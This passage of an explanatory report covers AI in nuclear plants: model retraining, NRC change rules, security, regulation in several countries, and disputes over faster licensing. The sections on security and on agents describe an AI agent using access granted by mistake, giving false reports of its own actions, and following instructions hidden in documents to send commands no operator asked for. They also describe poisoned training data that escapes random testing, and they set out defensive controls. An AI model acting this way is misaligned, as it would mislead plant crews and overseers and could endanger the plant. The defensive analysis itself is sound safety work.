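If the model is frozen, repeating the original simulator tests doesn't help, because the same inputs will produce the same outputs. Engineers first have to update the simulator to match changes to the plant, such as a new pump or fuel, and then rerun the simulated accidents. Monitoring for rare events therefore depends more on good records of plant changes than on statistics from the model.

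### An update, step by step

After technicians replace the pump, an update of the flow model might go like this:

1. Engineers confirm that the new pump explains the errors, by checking the meter and measuring the flow with a separate instrument.
2. They take the model out of use and collect data from the new pump at every speed the plant will use.
3. They train a new version and record the data, program, settings and random seed, so that somebody else can repeat the work. The IAEA suggests that a badly degraded model may need a completely new replacement, because repeated corrections can overfit it to recent data.
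4. They run regression tests, which include every case that earlier versions had to pass and every error that staff have found in service.
5. They compare the old and new versions case by case.
6. People who did not build the new version review the results, and the owner decides whether the change needs the regulator's approval.
7. The plant runs the new version for a while without using its estimates, and engineers investigate any surprising ones.
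8. The plant installs it and keeps the means to go back.

The comparison in step 5 has to go beyond the total score. Suppose the old version of a fault classifier got 950 of 1,000 test cases right and the new one gets 970. The new version may have corrected 35 old errors and made 15 new ones. If most of the 15 new errors involve broken steam generator tubes, the plant is probably worse off. An owner can guard against this by listing cases that every new version must get right, whatever its total score.

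Retraining a model repeatedly also weakens the evidence from testing. If developers train 20 versions that each fail once in 100 demands, there is a 63% chance that at least one will happen to pass the 300 tests meant to rule out that failure rate. The version the plant installs therefore needs new tests that were not used to choose it.

Restoring the old version is a good remedy for a programming mistake in the new one, but not after a change to the plant. After a pump is replaced, for example, the old flow model is wrong, so the safe fallback is to work without a model until the engineers have a good one. For a language-model assistant, going back also means restoring the standing instructions and document collection, because a revised procedure can change the assistant's answers even if the model is unchanged.

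### Does the NRC have to approve a retrained model?

Section 50.59 of the NRC's regulations lets US plants make many changes without asking the agency first. eCFR's *§ 50.59 Changes, tests, and experiments*, current to July 2026, does not mention AI, so a retrained model goes through the same process as a new valve. Slides by Nuclearn describe three stages: deciding whether the rule applies, screening the change, and evaluating it fully. They suggest about 100 applicability decisions for every ten screenings and one full evaluation.

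A change comes under the rule if it affects a design function, how that function is performed or controlled, or an evaluation showing that the function will work. Retraining a document search tool would normally affect none of these. Retraining a control-room adviser is a less clear case, because the procedures the rule covers include the operator actions and response times assumed in the plant's safety report. If the report assumes that a crew stops a leak within 30 minutes, an adviser that influences how the crew chooses its procedure may affect that assumption.

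If the change requires new technical specifications (the operating limits attached to the licence), the owner needs a licence amendment. Otherwise the owner has to apply eight criteria, which the table groups into five.

| The owner needs prior approval if the change would | For a retrained controller, engineers would |
|---|---|
| Cause more than a minimal increase in the frequency of an accident or the likelihood of a malfunction | Compare how often the old and new versions cause disturbances |
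| Cause more than a minimal increase in the consequences of either | Find the worst command that the new version can send |
| Make possible a new type of accident, or a malfunction with a new result | Look for errors that the old version could not make |
| Exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier that holds in radioactive material | Check those limits during the worst disturbance |
| Depart from a method of safety analysis in the safety report | Check whether the analysis itself uses the model |

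A change needs approval if it meets any one criterion, so a lower failure rate can't make up for a new kind of failure. This is a problem for a learned component, because it is hard to list all the errors a new version might make. Output limits could help. If conventional equipment restricts the controller to slow, small rod movements, engineers can analyse just once the worst movements it permits. The owner could then argue that no retrained version can produce a new result, but would still have to show that disturbances haven't become more frequent.

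The baseline for the comparison also moves, because the safety report is taken to include changes the owner has already made under the rule. Suppose each new version fails 5% more often than the last, and the owner judges each increase minimal. After ten updates, the failure rate is 63% higher than at the start. Owners can avoid this by also comparing each new version with the first approved one.

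The owner keeps a written evaluation of each change of this kind and sends the NRC summaries of these evaluations at least every 24 months. A plant that retrained a model every three months could therefore install eight versions between reports.

The NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, from July 2026, proposes changes to the rule. Owners could use calculated risk, such as the expected frequency of core damage, to show that an increase is minimal, provided they also preserve safety margins and layers of defence. The plant's risk model would have to cover the change fully. For a retrained controller, the risk model would presumably need a defensible failure probability, which is hard to obtain.

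The other proposal would let owners change computer models used in safety analysis without prior approval if they tested the models under a programme the NRC had approved for that kind of analysis. The agency would then judge how owners show that a model is credible instead of reviewing each model. The proposal doesn't cover models that control equipment or advise operators, but it shows how a regulator might approve a process instead of each version of a model.

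Neither change had taken effect by early October 2026. Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* reports that the NRC's chairman expected the commission to review a final rule around the end of the year or early in 2027. The NRC already accepts an alternative to the eight criteria for some newer reactors, as described in its *Guidance for Technology-Inclusive Risk-Informed Change Evaluation*.

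### Models that belong to a supplier

An owner can control versions only if it knows when they change. A supplier that runs the model on its own computers could replace it overnight with no visible change on the plant's screens. A contract can require a fixed version, notice of changes, and time to test a new version before the supplier withdraws the old one.

Plant staff can also check for hidden updates themselves by sending the model the same 100 test questions every day. If an update changes 3% of all answers, there is a 95% chance that at least one of the 100 will change. If it changes only one answer in 1,000, the chance is about 10%. The check requires a model that otherwise gives the same answer to the same question each time. The IAEA treats this property as separate from repeatable training, and a model may have one without the other.

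Running the model on site, as some plants must, gives the owner more control, but the owner still depends on whoever trained the model and on the software libraries it uses. The IAEA says that open-source libraries are cheap, but their versions and quality can be hard to verify. Proprietary tools usually come with better quality records but cost more.

### Deliberate changes

An attacker can cause the same kinds of change as ageing equipment or careless retraining, but can choose the ones least likely to be detected. This undermines evidence from random testing. If someone has corrupted the training data so that a model misbehaves on only one input in a million, 30,000 random tests have about a 3% chance of including such an input. Owners therefore also have to control who can alter the training data and record where it came from.

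Falsified measurements are dangerous because they can mislead the model and the crew at the same time. The IAEA's *Improving computer security anomaly detection techniques through coordinated research projects* warns that operators could be misled into taking the wrong action and argues that only automated detection of very small anomalies could inform them correctly. In a project that began in 2016, the agency and its partners used a simulator to produce data for training and evaluating machine-learning detectors.

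Such a detector can't catch every falsification. The model in the earlier three-sensor example flagged a single wrong reading but accepted a rise in all three. That is correct when the plant has really changed, but it means the model would also accept three readings that somebody had falsified consistently. A measurement that reaches the crew without passing through the same computers gives better protection than a more sensitive detector on the same data.

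A language model adds a further weakness because it receives both its instructions and the documents it reads as text, and may treat wording in a manual or condition report as an order. The result is bad advice or, if the assistant can also send commands, possibly an action that no operator requested. Plants can restrict who may add documents, but the more dependable protection is to give the assistant no commands that could do serious harm.

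Attackers can also overload a model with requests until it stops answering. The IAEA says plants may be unable to add capacity quickly because many models need special hardware. Attackers may also use AI, for example to write malware faster.

The agency advises matching security to the importance of the function, which could mean limiting the use of AI in the most critical functions. It also says that nobody has settled how to assess the security of these systems for regulatory approval. A research project approved in April 2025 is meant to help. According to the IAEA's *Enhancing Computer Security of Artificial Intelligence Applications for Nuclear Technologies*, researchers will identify the main vulnerabilities and suitable protections, and develop assessment tools and training. The page lists manipulated data and the protection of training data among the problems, but it describes only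 what is planned.

### One-way links

An AI adviser may need live readings from the plant network, documents from the office network and perhaps a model on a supplier's computers. Connecting them creates new routes into the plant network. A one-way link, or data diode, can close some of these routes. In a common design, the plant side has a light source and the office side has only a light detector, so no software error can reverse the flow.

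A one-way data diode suits a program that watches for drifting instruments, since technicians can act on its results weeks later. A controller also has to send commands back to the plant, which the diode would block. At Purdue's research reactor, the diode protected the reactor's own control system, but the safety of the separate command route depended largely on how little the auxiliary rod could affect the reactor.

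A one-way link also can't prevent several other problems:

- False readings on the plant side pass through it as easily as true ones.
- An operator who follows bad advice from the office side carries the error back across the link.
- New model versions have to enter the plant by another route, such as a portable drive, which needs its own checks.
- The sending side gets no confirmation that data arrived, so the receiving software has to detect gaps and old readings.

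### Agents with access to the plant

A language-model agent that can send commands needs limits that work even when it doesn't follow its instructions. An instruction such as "do not change any setpoints" is only more text for the model to interpret.

A safety case should assume that an agent may use any access it has, including access granted by mistake. Conventional software outside the agent's reach should hold the list of permitted commands and reject everything else. It should also log what the agent does, because the agent's own reports can be false. If the agent only needs to read pressures, its connection should be read-only. The plant also needs a way to disconnect the agent that doesn't pass through the agent itself, and crews should practise working after disconnecting it.

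## What do regulators require, and what is disputed?

Neither the United States nor Britain has nuclear regulations written specifically for AI. An owner who wants to install an AI adviser or controller must follow the rules for any other plant change and work out how they apply to a learned component. In the United States, which regulations apply depends on what the AI is used for. According to *Status Report on Regulatory Criteria*, AI that helps schedule maintenance may come under different regulations from AI used for training, and using AI to set a plant's operating limits would bring additional requirements.

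### What binds a plant owner

An American owner must comply with federal law, NRC regulations and the terms of the plant's licence. NRC regulatory guides describe methods that the agency's staff will accept for meeting a regulation, but they are not binding, and an owner may use a different method if it can convince the staff. Most owners follow the guides anyway, because arguing for another method takes time and may fail.

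An industry standard becomes binding only when a regulation or licence incorporates it. For example, NRC regulations incorporate an engineering code with requirements for testing equipment in service (Iyengar, 2026, *Public Meeting on Digital Condition Monitoring and Maintenance and Diagnostic (M&D) Centers*), so owners have to do those tests.

The 2024 paper by CNSC, ONR and NRC is not binding. According to its disclaimer, it represents neither requirements nor guidance from any of the three agencies, and any future guidance or rules would go through each agency's usual process. CNSC points readers to the same disclaimer in its *Trilateral Principles Paper on the Deployment of Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Activities*.

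The three regulators also warn that if one of them accepts a use of AI, the others may still want to do their own assessment. An owner therefore can't claim compliance with the paper, or treat a Canadian approval as sufficient in Britain. The paper is still a good indication of what reviewers in all three countries would ask.

### Installing an adviser in the United States

Suppose an American owner wants to install the adviser that recommends a procedure when the reactor is losing coolant. The work would go roughly like this:

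1. Engineers list the plant functions that the adviser could affect and the safety class of each. They also show that connecting it can't disturb the safety instruments it reads.
2. They apply section 50.59, described in the previous section, to decide whether the owner needs the NRC's approval first.
3. If so, the owner applies for a licence amendment and submits a safety analysis. The NRC's staff review it, send written questions and may audit the supporting records.
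4. The owner revises the procedures, the operators' training and the simulator, and tests the adviser with crews.
5. The owner brings the new computers and connections under the plant's cyber security plan.

If the owner decides it needs no prior approval, it can skip step 3, but NRC inspectors may later examine the decision and disagree.

A learned component in the protection system would face a much harder review. NRC regulations have long required reactor protection systems to meet IEEE 603, a standard for safety systems. The standard requires the protection system to work despite any single failure and to be independent of the control system. The owner would also need evidence of reliability, and nobody yet knows how to produce that evidence for rare accidents.

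### Installing the same adviser in Britain

British law mostly sets goals. The owner must reduce risks so far as is reasonably practicable, which means adding safety measures until the cost and trouble of another would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. A nuclear site licence has 36 standard conditions, many of which require the owner to make "adequate arrangements" without prescribing the details. Condition 22 covers changes to the plant. The owner ranks each proposed change by its safety significance, and ONR can require the owner to get its agreement before making the most significant ones.

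For the adviser, the owner would write a safety case and choose the standards that fit best. The three regulators use a nearly identical example, an AI system that helps control-room operators make decisions. They say no standard specifically covers such a system, so they suggest a gap analysis.

ONR's inspectors judge safety cases against published assessment principles, which are guidance to the inspectors and not law. When safety depends on software, they look for evidence that the developers followed good practice, and for separate evidence from independent checks of the finished product. With a trained network, the safety case would probably have to rely more on the independent checks, because much good programming practice has no equivalent in training.

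### Prescribed tests and stated goals

Check valves let water flow in only one direction, and emergency cooling systems depend on many of them. Iyengar describes the American testing requirements as traditionally prescriptive, and lists a project on monitoring check valves instead of testing them every quarter.

Suppose a valve can fail at any time and only a test reveals the failure. With a test every 91 days, a failure stays hidden for about 46 days on average. Suppose a machine-learning monitor then replaces the quarterly tests. It catches 90% of failures within a day, and technicians find the rest at a refuelling outage every 18 months. The missed failures stay hidden for about 274 days on average, but the average over all failures is only about 28 days. If the monitor caught just 80%, the overall average would be about 55 days, longer than with quarterly tests. The monitor has to catch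 at least about 84% of failures to improve on those tests.

Under a goal-setting regime, the owner could put this calculation in its safety case and drop the quarterly test if ONR had no objection. A prescriptive rule requires the owner to keep testing, however good the monitor is, until the NRC authorizes an alternative.

One advantage of prescriptive rules is that an owner who does the required test knows it has complied, and an inspector can check this in minutes. An owner given only a goal has to decide how much evidence is enough for a new kind of component, and may learn late in the project that the regulator disagrees.

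US and British regulation differ only in degree. The NRC's Maintenance Rule, for instance, requires plants to monitor how effective their maintenance is, which is closer to a goal than an instruction. British plants also follow many detailed standards, though mostly because they have committed to them in their own safety cases.

### Where American guidance falls short

In June 2023 the NRC began checking whether its regulations and guides could accommodate AI. Its contractor, the Southwest Research Institute, asked whether anyone could use AI within each guide's scope, whether the guide was flexible enough to allow this, and whether it would help a reviewer evaluate the result. The report came out in October 2024 (NRC document ML24290A059). The NRC says it covered more than 500 regulatory guides and found the framework "generally sufficient".

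The contractor found potential gaps in 71 guides, at most one in seven, and sorted them into eight categories. NEI Magazine describes them in some detail.

| Category | Potential gap |
|---|---|
| Implied manual actions | The wording takes for granted that a person does the task |
| Special computations | Reviewers have too little guidance on calculations that use AI |
| Testing before operation | Test programmes may leave out AI, including its malfunctions and security |
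| Habitable control rooms | An autonomous plant might need to protect equipment more than people |
| Periodic testing, monitoring and reporting | As with manual actions, but for routine checks; the largest category |
| Software for safety-related uses | Guides are adequate but may need a supplement for AI |
| Radiation safety support | Guides reserve some tasks for certified professionals |
| Training and human factors | It is unclear whether to train operators on functions that AI performs |

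The NRC's Regulatory Guide 1.114 contains an example of an implied manual action. Under the guide, the operator at the controls should stay where they can keep watching the instruments and reach the controls. If an AI system watched the instruments instead, the plant's owner would have to consider whether a person still needed to sit there. The guide doesn't cover this question because it was written without such a system in mind.

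In that case, however, a regulation, Section 50.54, also applies. It requires a licensed operator to be at the controls whenever the reactor is running, and lets only licensed operators manipulate them. An owner can propose an alternative to a guide, but needs an exemption to depart from a regulation. An unattended reactor would conflict with both the guide and the regulation, while an AI adviser would conflict with neither because the operator stays in place.

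Such explicit rules are uncommon. NEI Magazine reports that most regulations require an action without specifying that a human must do it. They also rarely dictate how engineers should do a calculation. The main exceptions are calculations of emergency core cooling and fracture toughness (how well steel resists cracking), for which the regulations call for physics-based models. A neural network trained only on data would not qualify, even if it were more accurate.

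A regulatory framework can be "generally sufficient" but still give owners little help. In Nextgov's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission to examine more nuanced requirements for AI* (2025), Matt Dennis of the NRC described the regulations as flexible enough to adapt. But a flexible regulation that allows an AI monitor doesn't specify how many test failures a reviewer should accept.

### Nine options for guidance

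An NRC working group then considered what to do about the gaps. In September 2025 Dennis presented the nine options it had discussed.

| Option | The group's view |
|---|---|
| A formal technical report | Preferred |
| A letter passing research findings to other NRC staff | Preferred |
| Interim guidance for reviewers | Preferred |
| A desk guide for staff | Preferred |
| One regulatory guide for all uses of AI | Preferred |
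| Revising existing guides one by one | Less desirable |
| Relying on consensus AI standards | Less desirable |
| Leaving regulations and guidance as they are | Less desirable |
| Starting a new rulemaking | Less desirable |

The group based these views on the known uses of AI in the industry and the maturity of the technology. A new regulation would bind everyone, but it would take years to write and might describe systems that nobody was still installing by the time it took effect. Doing nothing would cause problems sooner, because without guidance, Dennis says, applicants and reviewers both find it hard to tell whether an application is complete.

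None of the five preferred options would bind an owner. The group wanted each part of the NRC to choose the form that suits it, because a desk guide might help inspectors but be useless for writing a cyber security plan. It suggested starting with uses of AI that are already coming, such as online monitoring.

### A rehearsal with an easy case

One planned source of guidance is a report on a tabletop exercise in which one national laboratory wrote a mock safety application for an AI system and another reviewed it. Vilim, Munson and Dennis (2025) describe the exercise in *What Would Review of an AI Application Look Like?*. The application covered the use of PRO-AID, Argonne's equation-based fault-finding program, on a system that purifies liquid sodium.

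Sandia National Laboratories reviewed it in two steps. The first was a readiness check covering performance, bias and robustness, transparency, safety and security, and usability, each with four levels. For transparency, the levels run from a black box through a coarse and then a useful mental model to an accurate one. The full evaluation came next, and the reviewers sent Argonne questions such as these:

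- How did the developers divide the data between training and testing?
- What happens if a faulty sensor is removed from the calculation?
- How should the plant set the detection threshold and the prior probabilities?
- How will staff decide that the system needs recalibrating?

The question about prior probabilities matters because PRO-AID ranks possible faults by combining how likely each was beforehand with how well it fits the readings. Suppose the readings fit a pump fault three times as well as a sensor fault. If both faults were equally likely beforehand, the probability of a pump fault is 75%. If sensor faults are ten times as common, it falls to 23%. An owner who chose the wrong prior probabilities could therefore send technicians to the wrong equipment, even if the program had no errors.

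Vilim and colleagues concluded that applicants would do better work if they knew the criteria in advance. They left for later the important task of working out how accurate an AI system must be, based on its effect on the plant's safety. Until that is done, a reviewer can't use a rating of "medium confidence" to decide whether to approve a system.

The choice of PRO-AID as the example also made the exercise easier, because it relies largely on equations that engineers can inspect. The reviewers could therefore ask how Argonne had verified the physics. They would have much less to examine in a neural network that diagnosed the same faults, and even less in a language model.

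### What has appeared since

Vilim and colleagues expected the report in early 2026. NRC's *Data Science and Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Applications Workshops* lists it as a draft under review on the agenda of 12 March 2026, and no final version seems to have followed.

The NRC has made more progress on condition monitoring, which uses live data to assess the health of equipment. Iyengar lists five NRC research reports on it from a two-year period. The latest, from February 2026, explores how to match regulatory scrutiny to the risk. It considers how important the equipment is, what happens if the monitor fails, whether the method is proven or new, and whether the monitor describes, diagnoses or predicts the equipment's condition. By these factors, a familiar program that displays the temperature of a turbine bearing would need little review. A new learned model that predicts when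 an emergency pump will fail would need a lot, especially if technicians skip tests because of its predictions.

NRC researchers are also developing a framework for machine learning that monitors passive components, such as pipes. It covers autonomy, reliability and explainability, which would also be issues in a control room. But the agency has issued nothing comparable for AI that advises a crew or controls equipment.

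The NRC's strategy documents don't fill this gap, because they mostly cover the agency's own use of AI. *FY26 Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan* (Flanders) aims to give the NRC the right data, infrastructure and workforce. In September 2026, FedScoop's *NRC to reformulate its AI strategy amid OCIO reorg, other changes* reported that a new version was months away. Caroline Carusone, the NRC's chief AI officer, said that the agency needs to understand what an applicant's AI does, how it could fail and what evidence is involved. That describes the task sensibly, but an applicant couldn't design a test programme from it.

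On 29 September 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" and "AI". MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* explains that the new term covers the same technologies as the old legal definition and that agencies needn't revise existing regulations. NRC's *Super Intelligence* (2026) confirms that both terms refer to the same systems.

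An NRC page that mentions "SI-enabled plant monitoring" may therefore refer to something as simple as a kernel regression on pressure readings. The order does not change what an owner has to prove, but it calls for proposed legislation within 60 days to define the term, so the law could still change.

### Other countries and international standards

The available documents from other nuclear regulators describe more joint studies than national rules. Canada's regulator works with Britain and the United States, and stresses that AI poses security problems comparable to, and sometimes greater than, those of conventional software. France's regulator, ASNR, is writing a paper with the NRC and the German safety organisation GRS. According to the NRC, the paper is about software that helps regulators read and classify reports of past events, so it won't cover what French plants may install.

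South Korea has gone further in general law. Its AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, lists the safe management and operation of nuclear facilities among the fields in which AI can count as "high-impact". Companies that supply such systems must manage the risks, keep records and provide for human supervision. The act doesn't set a reliability standard for AI in reactors, which remains a matter for the nuclear regulator. No published nuclear rule on AI from Finland or China is documented well enough to compare.

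International standards set few requirements for AI in nuclear instrumentation and control. The IEC has published a technical report on the subject, TR 63468, but such reports are informative and set no requirements. Dennis says that existing AI standards from professional societies don't readily address the gaps the NRC's contractor found. NEI Magazine says that standards on ethics, safety and transparency are hard to turn into practical guidance. Owners will therefore probably keep using the nuclear software standards.

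The IAEA describes its 2025 review as general guidance on deploying AI in plants. The review is part of the agency's Nuclear Energy Series, which is separate from the IAEA safety standards that many countries model their own rules on. A planned IAEA publication on the safety of AI might have more influence on regulators, depending on which series it appears in.

### Does the EU's AI Act apply?

The EU's AI Act lists AI intended as a safety component in managing and operating the supply of electricity as a high-risk use. The Act doesn't name nuclear plants in that list, but it doesn't exempt them either. Since they supply electricity, its duties for high-risk uses will probably apply to some of their AI from December 2027, the start date after a delay agreed in 2026.

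It is difficult to decide what counts as a safety component. The act defines it as a part that performs a safety function, or whose failure endangers people or property. The act's introductory text is narrower for infrastructure, describing systems that directly protect the infrastructure or people but aren't necessary for the infrastructure to function.

A learned component that could trip the reactor would clearly qualify, and a document search tool almost certainly wouldn't. A power controller is harder to classify because its failure could start an accident, but the plant needs one to run and a separate system provides the protection. The status of a control-room advisory tool might depend on whether its supplier sells it for safety or for efficiency, even though the crew could use it the same way in both cases.

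For AI that does qualify, the supplier has to manage risks, control the quality of training data, keep logs and design the system so that people can oversee it. The act specifically mentions helping them stay aware of automation bias. These duties would add to those in national nuclear law. A supplier could reuse much of the work from a good nuclear safety case, but meeting the act wouldn't show that a reactor was safe.

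### Faster paperwork

Much of the argument over how fast to adopt AI concerns documents, and evidence about them is often confused with claims about running plants. *AI Application for Accelerating NRC Licensing Reviews* (Dave, 2026) contrasts the seven years and $500 million that the reactor designer NuScale spent with a mandated 18 months and a suggested $10 million. Supporters hope AI can close part of this gap.

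In one demonstration, the US Department of Energy (DOE) and its partners used an AI tool to turn an existing safety analysis into sections of an NRC licence application. ExecutiveGov's *DOE Demonstrates AI Tool to Accelerate Nuclear Reactor Licensing* reports that this took a day instead of the usual weeks. The tool produced a 208-page draft and listed missing information, according to a related ExecutiveGov story.

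Writing the draft is only a small part of the delay. If it normally took eight weeks, finishing it in a day would shorten a seven-year delay by about 2%. Dave's analysis of more than 1,200 documents suggests that more time could be saved on the questions and answers that dominate the dealings between the NRC and applicants. But a question often takes months to answer because it requires a new calculation or test, and a better draft helps only if it makes the question unnecessary.

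Heidy Khlaaf and Sofia Guerra, two specialists in the safety of critical systems, object to this whole approach in a 2025 report for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry. They argue that licensing is a process of finding and resolving safety problems, and that the documents only record it. Engineers who write a safety analysis have to think through what could fail. If a language model writes it, they may never do that, and small errors in the text can combine into a serious one. They also object to political pressure on regulators to speed up in order to power AI data centres.

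The two sides disagree more about tools that write the reasoning than about tools that find a missing table. When a tool converts an approved analysis into a new format, an engineer can check the result against the original. Khlaaf and Guerra's objection applies much more strongly when no engineer has done the analysis.

### Fewer people at the plant

DOE also has ambitions for AI in plant operation. At an IAEA symposium in Vienna in December 2025, the department's Rian Bahran said AI could double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade. According to the French technical publisher Techniques de l'Ingénieur, he also thought AI could limit human involvement in plant management and power production to 5%.

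The 5% figure comes from a second-hand account of a talk, not from a published DOE target, and the account doesn't say what the percentage measures. If it means working hours, the plant would need far fewer staff. If it means decisions, a crew that now makes 200 decisions in a shift would make ten, probably the hardest ones. Operators would then have very little practice for difficult cases, the problem that Bainbridge described in 1983.

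FedScoop is more cautious about Prometheus, one of the projects meant to realize these ambitions. The project has $60 million in federal funding and aims to speed up every stage from manufacturing to operation over three years. Its leader at Idaho National Laboratory told the NRC's workshop that good relations with the agency would be very important.

In E&E News' *How the NRC lost its independence*, a White House spokesperson says that the regulatory regime has stifled nuclear energy for decades. The article describes new 18-month deadlines for reviewing reactor designs and a wholesale revision of the NRC's rules, led by the White House. Supporters of these changes can point out that delay also does harm, since a monitor that would catch failing pumps is no use until it is approved.

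Techniques de l'Ingénieur concludes the opposite, that bringing AI into plants increases the need for regulation. It cites Guerra's view that human expertise is essential to safety, and notes that errors by AI tools can cascade.

### Industry's case

Plant owners and suppliers mostly ask for less than an autonomous reactor. At an NRC workshop in 2024, the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's US trade association, called for a flexible framework that encourages innovation while ensuring safety and transparency. Lamb's *Summary of the September 17, 2024, Public Workshop on Artificial Intelligence* records that industry also asked for regulatory sandboxes to work through safety-related uses with the NRC. RegLab has since tried the sandbox approach internationally.

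Their safety argument is that ordinary alarms often sound only when equipment is close to failing, whereas a model that has learned normal behaviour can warn earlier. At the public meeting where Iyengar spoke, the supplier Curtiss-Wright described such a case at a plant it didn't name. Its monitoring staff saw that the oil in a bearing had become about 20 °F hotter than usual. The control system showed the oil pump running, but someone went to look and found it had stopped without setting off an alarm. The indication was wrong, as the valve light at Three Mile Island had been, and here an independent measurement revealed the error.

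Another supplier, Metroscope, described software that found three drain valves left open after a start-up. Closing them recovered 6 megawatts, worth about 2 million dollars a year at an illustrative price of 40 dollars per megawatt-hour. Owners therefore have good reasons to buy such tools even if safety doesn't improve. Both examples come from companies that sell the software, and neither says how many faults its software missed.

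The best evidence of saved labour comes from inspection. The American Nuclear Society's *IAEA publishes 2026 World Fusion Outlook*, a news page that also covers other nuclear stories, reports that the Swedish owner Vattenfall qualified and used AI-assisted ultrasonic inspection at Ringhals 3 in 2025. The method cut data review work by up to 95%, and its later use at Ringhals 4 saved about a week. An independent qualification body took part, which makes this stronger evidence than a supplier's trial. The case also shows that a regulated industry can accept a learned component when the task is narrow and testers can prepare samples with known flaws.

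None of this supports a smaller control-room crew. An inspector who saves days of reading by using AI can use some of that time to examine difficult signals, whereas replacing an operator with AI removes someone who could notice its errors. The staffing rules already imply that, to justify cutting the crew, an owner would have to show that the remaining operators can manage without the AI.

### What the deadlines change

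| Claim | What it concerns | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| AI can draft licence documents in a day | Paperwork | One demonstration that DOE and its partners reported |
| AI can cut a review to 18 months | Paperwork and the regulator's judgement | A political deadline, not a result |
| AI can shorten weld inspection | Maintenance | Use at two Swedish reactors |
| AI can warn of failing equipment | Monitoring | Individual successes, mostly from suppliers |
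| AI can reduce human involvement to 5% | Plant control and management | None from an operating power plant |

Deadlines for reviewing paperwork can still affect plant control. Suppose a new reactor design relies on AI to allow a smaller crew. In an 18-month review, the regulator can examine the developers' tests and ask for some more, but can't wait for operating experience. Even for drifting transmitters, which are common, many plants would need about that long to collect evidence. No review period would be long enough to collect it for accidents. The developers therefore have to submit the evidence with their application, and the regulator has to be free to refuse approval if they don't.

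AI could also weaken the regulator's review. Carusone says the NRC is exploring AI for licensing, rulemaking and inspections, and that staff need to know how to challenge its results. Suppose an applicant's engineers and their AI overlook a hazard in one application out of 50, and a separate reviewer catches nine in ten of these omissions. One application in 500 then passes review with a hazard overlooked. If the reviewer relies on the same model and catches only half, the figure rises to one in 100. The NRC could avoid much of this risk by having its reviewers list the hazards themselves before they read any AI output.
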